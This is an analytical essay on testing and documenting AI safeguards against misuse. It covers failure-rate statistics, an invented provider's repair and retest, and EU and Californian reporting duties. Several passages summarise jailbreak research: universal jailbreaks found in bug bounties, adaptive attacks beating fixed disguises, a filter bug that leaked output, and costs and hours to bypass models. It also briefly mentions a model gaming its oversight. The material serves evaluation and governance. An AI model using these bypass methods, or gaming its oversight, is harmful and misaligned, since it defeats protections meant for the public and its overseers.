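A fixed number is easier to enforce. An official only has to count the failures, every company faces the same limit, and none can change it before a difficult launch. However, one number can't suit every harm. A 10 percent failure rate may be tolerable for clumsy remarks about people from another region, but it would be reckless for help with biological weapons. A regulator could set a separate limit for each risk, but the same percentage would still mean different things on easy and hard questions.

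Providers that set their own limits can make them stricter where the harm is worse and tighten them as they learn more. So far, though, companies have mostly used this freedom to avoid numbers. xAI's 1 in 20 was the only limit on a safeguard's failure rate in the Frameworks discussed above, and xAI has since removed it. Outside graders can put some pressure on companies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, assesses Frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A bad grade may embarrass a company but doesn't oblige it to choose a limit.

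The better compromise is probably for regulators to set the method and let providers choose the failure limit. A rule could require a published limit for each serious risk, test questions the provider has not used in training, a minimum sample, and an allowance for chance. It could also prohibit changes between the first test and the release. A provider could still choose a lax limit, but everyone would see it. Officials would not need to know the right failure rate for every risk, which is the main difficulty with fixed numbers.

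### What a clean test proves

Any pass mark has to allow for luck. If a safeguard's true failure rate is *p* and a team makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that the team sees no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a true failure rate of 0.3 percent and 1,000 attempts, that chance is 0.997^1000, or about 5 percent. The chance is lower for a safeguard that fails more often.

Statisticians therefore call 0.3 percent the 95 percent upper bound. For *n* tests without a failure, the bound is about 3/*n*, because solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests have not shown this. A company that reports "no failures in 1,000 tests" has not ruled out a failure rate of 0.3 percent, which would produce about 30,000 failures in 10 million similar attempts.

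Each failure in a test raises the upper bound on the model's true failure rate. A model that barely passes the Chinese test, with 100 unsafe answers in 1,000, could have a true failure rate of nearly 12 percent on questions of that kind, and the standard does not account for this uncertainty.

The formula also requires independent attempts. The provider in the invented case ran 100 scripts ten times each, and ten runs of one script tend to turn out alike. In the worst case, where all ten always have the same outcome, the 1,000 runs contain only as much information as 100. A clean result would then give an upper bound of 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Running each script another ten times would double the number of runs but add little evidence.

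### Why the arithmetic fails against attackers

Even a large and varied test is weak evidence of how well a safeguard will withstand people who are trying to defeat it. The upper bound holds for future requests that resemble a random draw from the test, but attackers look for the few requests that work. If 3 wordings in 1,000 get past a safeguard, most users will never come across one. But an attacker who finds one can reuse it and post it online, and the failure rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100 percent.

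Even at a low failure rate, a persistent attacker can succeed. If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic uses a different kind of limit for some of its safeguards. It recommends that developers make a strong case that their measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". It expects to meet this standard itself but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. This standard suits the problem better than a percentage does, but it is harder to test. A company could measure how many hours a skilled team needs to find a method that works repeatedly, and how quickly its own staff notice and block that method. Such a limit should accompany the failure rate because the two measure different things.

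### The provider's pass mark

The figures in this example are invented. Based on the use of an earlier product, the provider estimates that users will seek help with a cyberattack in about 2,000 long conversations a year. At the current success rate of 6 percent, they would succeed in 120 of them. The 5 percent limit in the Californian example would still allow 100, while a 0.5 percent limit would allow 10, few enough for the security staff to investigate each one. The provider therefore sets its pass mark at 0.5 percent and records the date and its reasoning before its engineers change the safeguard.

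The first draft of the rule reads "fewer than 0.5 percent of attempts succeed". Suppose an improved safeguard then fails in 4 of 1,000 attempts. The measured rate is 0.4 percent, but the one-sided 95 percent upper bound is about 0.9 percent, which would mean 18 successful attempts a year. The head of product would like to count the result as a pass because the measured rate is under the limit. The chief risk officer points out that the draft does not specify which figure has to be under the limit, and rewrites the rule to apply the limit to the upper bound.

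| Failures in 1,000 independent attempts | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | Meets the 0.5% pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% | No |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.91% | No |

Under this rule, even a safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, a fifth of the permitted rate, would fail the test about a quarter of the time by chance. A larger test would be fairer. With 5,000 attempts, the safeguard could fail 16 times and still pass. But at ten minutes per conversation, grading them would take more than 800 hours, or twice that with two graders for each. The provider settles for 1,000 attempts and uses a different script for each so that they are closer to independent.

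The upper bound accounts only for sampling error, not for a model that recognises the test, grading mistakes, or an attacker who adapts. The Code's safety margin has to cover these possibilities too, so the provider adds a separate limit for attacks by skilled people.

The rule also has to cover what happens when a safeguard narrowly fails a test. The provider fixes the number of attempts in advance and permits another test only after its engineers have changed the safeguard. Otherwise, after 4 failures in 1,000 attempts, the provider could run another 1,000, see no failures, and combine the results. The upper bound for 4 failures in 2,000 is about 0.46 percent, which would pass. A provider that can extend a test whenever it dislikes the result has several chances to pass by luck.

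## Fixing a failure and showing that the fix works

In the invented case, the provider's safeguard fails in 6 percent of scripted long conversations, against a pass mark of 0.5 percent. The provider's engineers will change something, and the failure rate will probably drop. But the change counts as a documented mitigation only if the record connects it to the cause of the failure and to a new test that the change could have failed.

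### From finding to closure

Someone first has to decide how serious a finding is, because that determines how fast the company acts and who may accept the remaining risk. AI companies have no common scale for this. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it leaves to the attacker, and how easily others could find it. Staff may raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it.

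That rule is sensible because most of the pressure before a launch is to lower the rating. The first criterion is more debatable, for the same reason as Google's comparison with already public models. A jailbreak scores zero overall if it gives attackers nothing beyond what other public tools offer, however badly the safeguard failed.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates the bypass as minor because weaker models could produce the same results. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and restored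 access on July 1. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also admits that the new filter flags harmless coding requests more often, but does not say how much more often. The 99 percent applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, so a reader cannot tell how well the filter works against variations of that technique.

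To look for the cause, developers can test each layer of a safeguard separately. In the invented case, the engineers go back to the 60 failed conversations and discover that the filter had judged each message by itself. When they give it the whole conversation, it catches 41 of the 60. They also notice that the refusal training contained hardly any long conversations. The provider opens this entry, again with invented details:

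| Entry | Long-conversation failure |
|---|---|
| Severity | High: the method needs no special skill and works on many kinds of request |
| Cause | Filter ignores earlier messages; too few long conversations in the refusal training. Confidence moderate, since 19 failures remain unexplained |
| Fix | Filter reads the whole conversation; engineers add training examples based on the 100 old scripts |
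| Owner and deadline | Head of safeguards engineering, 30 days; no release before closure |
| Retest | Old scripts, 1,000 new scripts by people who did not work on the fix, and skilled testers |
| Remaining risk | To follow after the retest |
| Sign-off | Chief risk officer, who does not report to the owner of the fix |

The deadline matters more when the model is already on the market. The company must then also decide how to protect people until the fix is ready, and a temporary restriction may be the only measure it can apply the same day.

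### What each kind of fix can be shown to achieve

A provider can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, restrict access or withdraw the model. These measures differ in what a test can establish about them.

| Fix | What the provider can demonstrate | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | More refusals on a given set of attacks | Whether the model learned the principle or the examples, and what else changed |
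| Input and output filters | Attacks blocked and harmless requests refused, with the filter on and off | New attacks designed to get past the filter |
| Account monitoring | How quickly staff detect and stop test accounts | How much help a real attacker gets before that |
| Restricted access | Who can use the model and how the provider checked them | What approved users, or thieves of their accounts, will do |
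| Withdrawal | That the provider's service no longer answers | Copies outside the provider's control |

Retraining can have a large effect. Before the launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits new training techniques and describes the model as more robust across longer interactions too. But Astra differs from its predecessor in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

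Filters are easier to assess because engineers can switch them on and off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on a sample of prompts from a red-team exercise. The attacks succeeded about 16 percent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 percent against one trained to refuse. An input filter cut the rate to 2 percent, and adding an output filter cut it to 0.5 percent, so nearly all of the reduction on these prompts came from the filters.

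Account monitoring and restricted access leave the flaw in place but reduce the number of people who can exploit it. They depend on the company knowing who its users are. The June export controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, but it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A provider that plans to restrict access in an emergency should test beforehand whether it can do so.

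Most companies combine several measures. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, for example, has separate sections on safety training, a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual accounts and trust-based access.

### "Sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure"

Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. The mitigations are meant to keep risk acceptable, so "sufficiently" means robust enough to keep risk within the limits that the signatory has set and justified.

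The signatory must also consider how it releases the model. If anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, the provider can't repair the downloaded copies later. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that users of such models can cheaply remove the refusal training and disable the filters. Before releasing an open model, the provider therefore has to show that the risk is acceptable even without those safeguards, or that it has found protections that survive such changes.

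Under Appendix 3.3, the more a signatory's acceptance of the risk relies on a mitigation, the broader and deeper the tests of that mitigation must be. The invented provider relies entirely on its safeguard, so a quick check would not be enough. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and take three matters into account.

The first is the extent to which mitigations "work as planned". During Anthropic's bug bounty in 2024 and 2025, one participant seemed to have defeated the filters completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the success to a programming error in the software around the output filter. The error let up to 128 tokens (fragments of text) through after the filter had flagged the answer. A provider that tests a filter only in the laboratory would miss such an error.

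The second is whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted the mitigation. This includes past successes as well as new attempts, so a provider should keep a record of every known bypass and try each one again after every change. Passing that test shows that old flaws have not returned, but the safeguard may still be weak against new attacks.

The third is the probability that the mitigation's effectiveness will change. Somebody may publish a new attack, or the provider may put a stronger model behind the same filter. AISI warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands messages that the weaker monitoring model can't. The provider may also change what it blocks. Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 describes much the same safeguards as for Fable 5, except that the newer model allows some vulnerability discovery. A test result from one version may therefore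 not apply to the next, even if the safeguard keeps its name.

### Constitutional Classifiers, from prototype to successor

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for one safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers. These filters are language models that Anthropic trains on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on most of the dangerous requests in a field. The first versions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

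Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Of the 405 people invited, 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours (plausible range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

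The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product. Anthropic then built an improved version and tested it on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the new version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7 percent.

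The version of the filter that withstood thousands of hours of attack was impractical. The improved, practical version had been tested only on generated prompts, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers had not specifically targeted it.

A public challenge followed in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. No participant got through all eight in the first five days, but by the end of the week four had, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not update the filters during the week. Both points are fair, but a reader could not have inferred from the 4.4 percent figure that somebody would find a universal jailbreak within days.

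*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described a successor. The team had first attacked the previous generation again and found that its output filter missed some harmful answers because it read them without the user's request. The new filter reads both together, much like the invented provider's repair. In the final system, a check of the model's internal signals, which uses very little compute, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a larger filter.

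| System | Test | Result | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Bug bounty, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% | Too high for practical use |
| 2025 improved version | 10,000 generated prompts | 4.4% succeeded | 0.38 points more than without filters | 23.7% more than without filters |
| 2025 public challenge | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak | Not measured | Not measured |
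| 2026 production system | About 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One high-risk flaw, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% | 3.5% of the previous generation's filter cost |

The savings are impressive, but the gain in robustness is less certain than it looks. Testers found 13 high-risk flaws in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation, 5 in 569,000 on an intermediate version, and 1 in 198,000 on the final one. Even if the final version were no better than the intermediate one, testers would have about a 48 percent chance of finding at most one flaw in 198,000 attempts. The evidence of improvement over the previous generation is stronger, especially with all the newer versions combined, but the questions and rewards also changed over that period.

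Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that no one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the intermediate version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bug bounty without a winner therefore shows only what its participants could do in the time they had. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers have found further flaws, some after deployment, and the company used these findings to improve the filters.

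### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

Later models show the same gap between saved prompts and live attackers. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Almost all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adjusted step by step. If Anthropic had tested only fixed disguises, it would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

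*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites a tool that generates new tests and finds substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test sets do. It also cautions that an attack success rate can vary between sessions, so the result of a single before-and-after comparison may be partly due to chance.

For this reason, AISI reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They had found one in every system AISI had tested by December 2025. For biological misuse, this took 10 minutes on one system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours on another released six months later, using a new method. That is a real improvement, but it did not extend to all harmful content. In the summary of his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), AISI's Xander Davies gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10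 minutes for other harmful content.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. OpenAI may well have fixed the flaw, but the public evidence shows only an attempted fix, without confirmation from the experts who found the flaw.

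A developer also cannot count on the next model being safer because it is more capable. In 2025, AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public challenge in which people attacked AI agents. AISI later compared how often a selection of these attacks worked on models of differing capability. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

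In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates what an attacker using its automated tools would spend to find a way around a model's safeguards that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate for Grok 4.5 is $58 across all fields and $24 for cyberattacks alone, and the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is under $300. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and puts the cost at more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert help increased the number of successful methods about tenfold, so FAR.AI presents its results as a minimum standard and does not certify any model as secure.

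Both hours and dollars depend on who is attacking, and they measure only the cost of the first success, not of copying it.

### The retest in the invented case

The engineers finish the repair in 24 days. On the 100 old scripts, again run ten times each, failures fall from 60 to 4 per 1,000 runs. The head of product wants to close the finding, but the engineers wrote the new training examples from those scripts, so the safeguard was in effect trained on this test.

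The provider then runs each of the 1,000 new scripts once against the repaired safeguard, which fails on 22. To check whether the new scripts are harder, the provider also runs them against the old safeguard, which fails on 71. The graders judge both versions blind. The repair therefore removed about 69 percent of the failures on unfamiliar scripts, compared with 93 percent on the familiar ones.

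The provider also checks whether the fix disrupts ordinary use. The old safeguard wrongly interrupted 6 of 2,000 ordinary long programming sessions, and the new one interrupts 15. The skilled testers also try again and take nine hours to find a way around the new safeguard that works repeatedly. Nobody timed them in the first round, so the provider can't say how much effort the fix has added.

The staff then argue about how to describe the result:

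| Draft sentence | May the provider write it? |
|---|---|
| "We have fixed the long-conversation failure." | No. The safeguard still fails on 22 of 1,000 new scripts |
| "Failures fell from 6 to 0.4 percent." | Only if it adds that the engineers used these scripts to build the fix |
| "Failures fell from 6 to 2.2 percent." | No. The two figures come from different scripts |
| "On 1,000 new scripts, failures fell from 7.1 to 2.2 percent." | Yes, with the dates, versions and grading rules |
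| "The safeguard is robust against skilled attackers." | No. The testers got past it in nine hours |

The repair is worth keeping, but the chief risk officer does not sign off. At a 2.2 percent failure rate, the provider would expect about 44 successful requests for attack help a year, more than the 10 it had decided to accept. Even the result on the old scripts, 4 failures, would have missed the pass mark once the provider allowed for chance. The provider keeps the finding open and records 2.2 percent as the current remaining risk.

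The provider can repair the safeguard again or reconsider limiting the length of conversations, an option it had postponed in its risk register. A second repair will need to be tested with another set of scripts, because the engineers will have studied the 22 failures by then.

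## Writing the record: what the documents must contain

The provider in the invented case cannot release its model yet, because the repaired safeguard still fails in 22 of 1,000 new scripted conversations, but it can start on the paperwork now. It will need several documents, since the EU and California require different facts about the same model and let different people read them.

### The Model Report, item by item

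Under Commitment 7 of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a provider that signs the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market. A single report may cover several models if one model cannot be understood without the others, and smaller companies may go into less detail.

Measure 7.1 requires the provider to describe in general terms how it built the model, what the model can do and tends to do, how people use it, and how the safeguards differ between versions. The provider must also supply the system prompt and state how it wants the model to behave, including which topics the model should refuse. Officials can then compare the test results with this description. If the invented provider says its model should refuse to help with cyberattacks, it can't later describe the 22 failures as borderline answers to legitimate questions.

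Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding", is central to the report. The provider must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and explain how it reached the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which commits it to a claim that could prove wrong. The invented provider's pass mark assumes that users will seek help with an attack in about 2,000 long conversations a year. If monitoring showed 5,000, the provider would have to redo its justification, and the report should state the number at which this becomes necessary.

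Providers must present the evidence under Measure 7.3, including all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. They must explain how they ran and scored each test, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how much access and time the testers had. They must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk at full ability. They must describe each safety mitigation's limitations and how it meets the Code's standard of robustness. The report also covers protection against theft of the model and the provider's plans for developing it over the next six months.

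The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These show an official what a test conversation looked like and whether the grading was sensible, but they are a poor way to find failures. If a safeguard fails in 2.2 percent of conversations, five random samples will contain no failure about 89 percent of the time (0.978^5), and an official would need about 135 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Even if it doesn't, providers must add individual examples that materially help to understand a risk, so the invented provider should attach some of its 22 failures.

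Under Measure 7.4, the provider adds any available reports from outside evaluators, or explains why it did not need an outside evaluator. Measure 7.5 covers changes that affect the wider risk landscape, such as a training technique that makes powerful models much cheaper, or a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow.

### Deadlines, updates and the ten-year rule

The provider must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code does not make the provider wait for approval. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape, but need not include the test results. The public may therefore be using a model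 for about three weeks before officials see the test results behind the provider's safety argument.

After release, a provider must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its justification (Measure 7.6). Such grounds can arise when one of the conditions the provider named comes true, when a similar model from another company causes or nearly causes a serious incident, or when a better test method becomes available. If the provider changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, for instance by giving it a new tool, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before the change reaches users. A provider must also update the report on each of its most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe to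 an earlier model. The provider must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally, with a changelog that gives the version number, the date and the reasons.

The signatory must give the AI Office the unredacted Framework within five business days of its approval. At least once a year after a model's release, the signatory must also check whether it followed the Framework and list every case in which it did not, with the reason.

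Measure 10.1, under Commitment 10, requires the provider to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations for at least ten years after release, and to give them to the AI Office on request. This retention rule comes just before the passage on "key decisions", so it isn't clear that it applies to them. A signatory could argue that it may delete the minutes of its release meeting after a year or two, but doing so would be unwise because those minutes are the best evidence of why it accepted the risk. The provider must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

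The public gets much less. Signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken a safeguard.

### The technical files and the Californian report

For models with systemic risk, Section 2 of Annex XI adds entries to the technical documentation that the EU AI Act itself requires. The first is a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies, with results, criteria, metrics and the method for identifying limitations. The second, where applicable, describes "the measures put in place for the purpose of conducting" adversarial testing. Read literally, the second entry covers how the provider organised its red team but not what the team found. Describing the set-up is not enough, however, because red-teaming is also a way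 of evaluating the model, so its findings, including the 14 percent from improvised conversations, belong under the first entry.

High-risk systems need a different file. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to draw up the file before release, show in it that the system complies, and keep it up to date. National authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that check certain products before sale, read the file. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to the contents of the file and how long to keep it.

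The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the required contents. For the customer with the hiring tool, they include the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements, and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system. If the customer withheld employment dates from the model and the rankings became less accurate, that trade-off belongs in the file. Annex IV does not mention red-teaming, but it is stricter than the Code in one respect, because it requires the test logs themselves and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". A signature makes it much harder for a manager to claim later that nobody senior knew about a result.

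California's SB 53 requires every developer of a covered model to publish a transparency report before or at release, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company (AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their Framework. Because only summaries are required, large developers have a lot of discretion over how much detail to give, and they need not publish sample conversations or their reasons for accepting a risk.

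Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

| Document | What it must contain about testing and risk | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report, under the Code | All relevant results, random samples, limits of each safeguard, reasons for proceeding and when they would fail | AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
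| Annex XI file | Evaluation strategies and results; how the provider set up adversarial testing; design choices | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Annex IV file | Design trade-offs, suitability of metrics, test logs, signed and dated test reports, risk management system | National authorities and notified bodies |
| SB 53 transparency report | Summaries of risk assessments and results, and of outside evaluators' involvement | Anyone |
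| SB 53 internal-use summary | Summary of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use | Office of Emergency Services |

A company can use one set of test records for all of these documents. It is safer to start from the complete record and cut than to start from the Californian summary and pad it out for the AI Office, which a company might do because everyone will see the summary.

### Whether "reasons for proceeding" make a safety case

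A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. The author states the main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each one, and explains why the evidence supports it.

For the invented model, the main claim might be that the risk of cyber misuse through the chat product is acceptable. It depends on at least these smaller claims:

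- At most ten users a year will get help with an attack in a long conversation.
- The scripts are a fair guide to what real users will try.
- Staff will notice and block a new way around the safeguard before it spreads.

The first claim is false on the current evidence, since the provider expects about 44. The second is doubtful because improvised attacks succeeded more than twice as often as scripted ones before the repair. Nobody has tested the third. The provider might have spent weeks lowering the failure rate without noticing that its argument also depended on how fast its staff respond.

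Measures 7.2 and 7.3 together require most of the material for such a case, including the conditions that would defeat it, but not the structure. A signatory may write 40 pages of results followed by a paragraph concluding that the risk is acceptable, and leave officials to work out which results support the conclusion. The Code's requirement for a "detailed justification" gives the AI Office grounds to object, but a provider could reasonably reply that it was never told to connect each result to a claim.

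Companies have been careful about how much they promise. Anthropic called its pilot document on sabotage by its own models a "risk report" rather than an "affirmative case" because the latter might imply that it was arguing it had reached a particular, pre-determined level of risk. That is honest, but a regulator reading the reasons for proceeding needs the argument Anthropic declined to make, that the risk is below the limit.

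A company that writes its own case also has an incentive to find it convincing. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating AI research and expected the company to revise the public version as a result. If a company spells out the steps of its argument, reviewers can at least challenge specific ones.

### Two system cards and a Framework against the lists

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, are the nearest thing the public has to a Model Report. California's SB 53 also lets developers include the transparency report it requires in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 meets many of the requirements. It explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards and identifies which one each test used. It also states that the tests used the final version unless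 otherwise specified, and that Anthropic ran most evaluations in-house. It includes unwelcome results, such as the finding that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models did.

Other parts of the card are vague. Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" because the model is better at cyberattacks, but the card's summary gives no figure for the margin. The phrase seems to mean that the filters block some harmless requests as a precaution. The Code uses "safety margin" differently, so readers might confuse the two meanings. A smaller problem is that the card's introduction only calls Claude multilingual, while SB 53 requires developers to state which languages a model supports.

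Anthropic's treatment of manipulation is more troubling. A version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. Both are real weaknesses, but a safety margin is meant partly to cover doubt about a test. OpenAI, for comparison, strengthened Astra's safeguards once it determined that the model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The table of contents lists no section on what would overturn Anthropic's decision to release. Anthropic may have given this information to the AI Office, whose version of the record should be fuller.

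Anthropic's Framework is harder to check because the company spreads its commitments over two documents. The July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy has a changelog going back to 2023 and sections on redactions and external review, but it has no chapter, rating or threshold for offensive cyber capability (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with SB 53 and also uses for the EU's Code, covers that capability. Anyone who checked only the better-known policy would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no legal Framework for cyberattacks.

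OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra documents corrections well. Its changelog dates and explains each revision, including the removal of a chart that OpenAI thought was confusing, though it has no version numbers. The card's table of resistance to fixed jailbreaks includes 95 percent confidence intervals. OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. It added examples of the model's reasoning to show what it means by a model gaming its oversight. These help readers understand the concept, but OpenAI chose them, and the Code calls for random samples because chosen examples may not be typical.

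### Why the reports are hard to compare

A regulator who receives ten good Model Reports may still be unable to tell which model is the most dangerous. GovAI found this problem in biological-risk evaluations, where providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. One company might measure how much better novices do with the model than with a search engine, and another might compare the model's answers with an expert's. Both could report a 20 percent improvement, but the two figures would not be comparable. GovAI also found little information on how providers monitor new biological-risk findings, pass them up the company and respond.

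It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Providers should also report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse, and tie each capability threshold to a specific response. Some of its nine recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. With a standard format, companies may prepare for the standard test and neglect better ones. A common core of tests, with room for extra ones, would avoid most of this problem.

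Reports from one company can also be hard to compare over time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its models may give dangerous people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They arguably would have met the old one. There may be good reasons for the change, but a reader who sees "below the threshold" in two successive reports needs to know that the threshold changed between them.

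Some differences come from choices that look technical. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what Astra could do. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, refuses 25 and fails at 15 (invented figures). It scores 85 percent under OpenAI's rule and 60 percent if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one, because a refusal doesn't show that the model can't do the task. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where providers make such choices, so that they have to declare each one. This would help, although providers could still declare a choice without saying anything useful about it. Publishing the raw counts would be simpler and would let readers apply whichever rule they liked.

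### Candour and exposure

A detailed record can hurt the company that wrote it. Attackers can learn from it, competitors can copy from it, and a claimant can quote it in court.

Redaction rules depend on who reads the document. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and must keep it confidential. In California, developers may redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

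Readers of a redacted report have to trust the company's reasons for the cuts, unless someone else has seen the original. Anthropic (2025) gave its internal reviewers and METR all the text it cut from its pilot report and asked them whether the cuts were appropriate. For a later report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR saw five passages missing from the public version. In that review, METR tries to mark where non-public evidence affected its conclusions, so that outsiders can tell which ones they cannot check. The cuts can be large. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including the title.

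In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a stage called discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice from discovery. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke write in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that companies have a reason not to document red-teaming if the documents could later show that they knew about a flaw.

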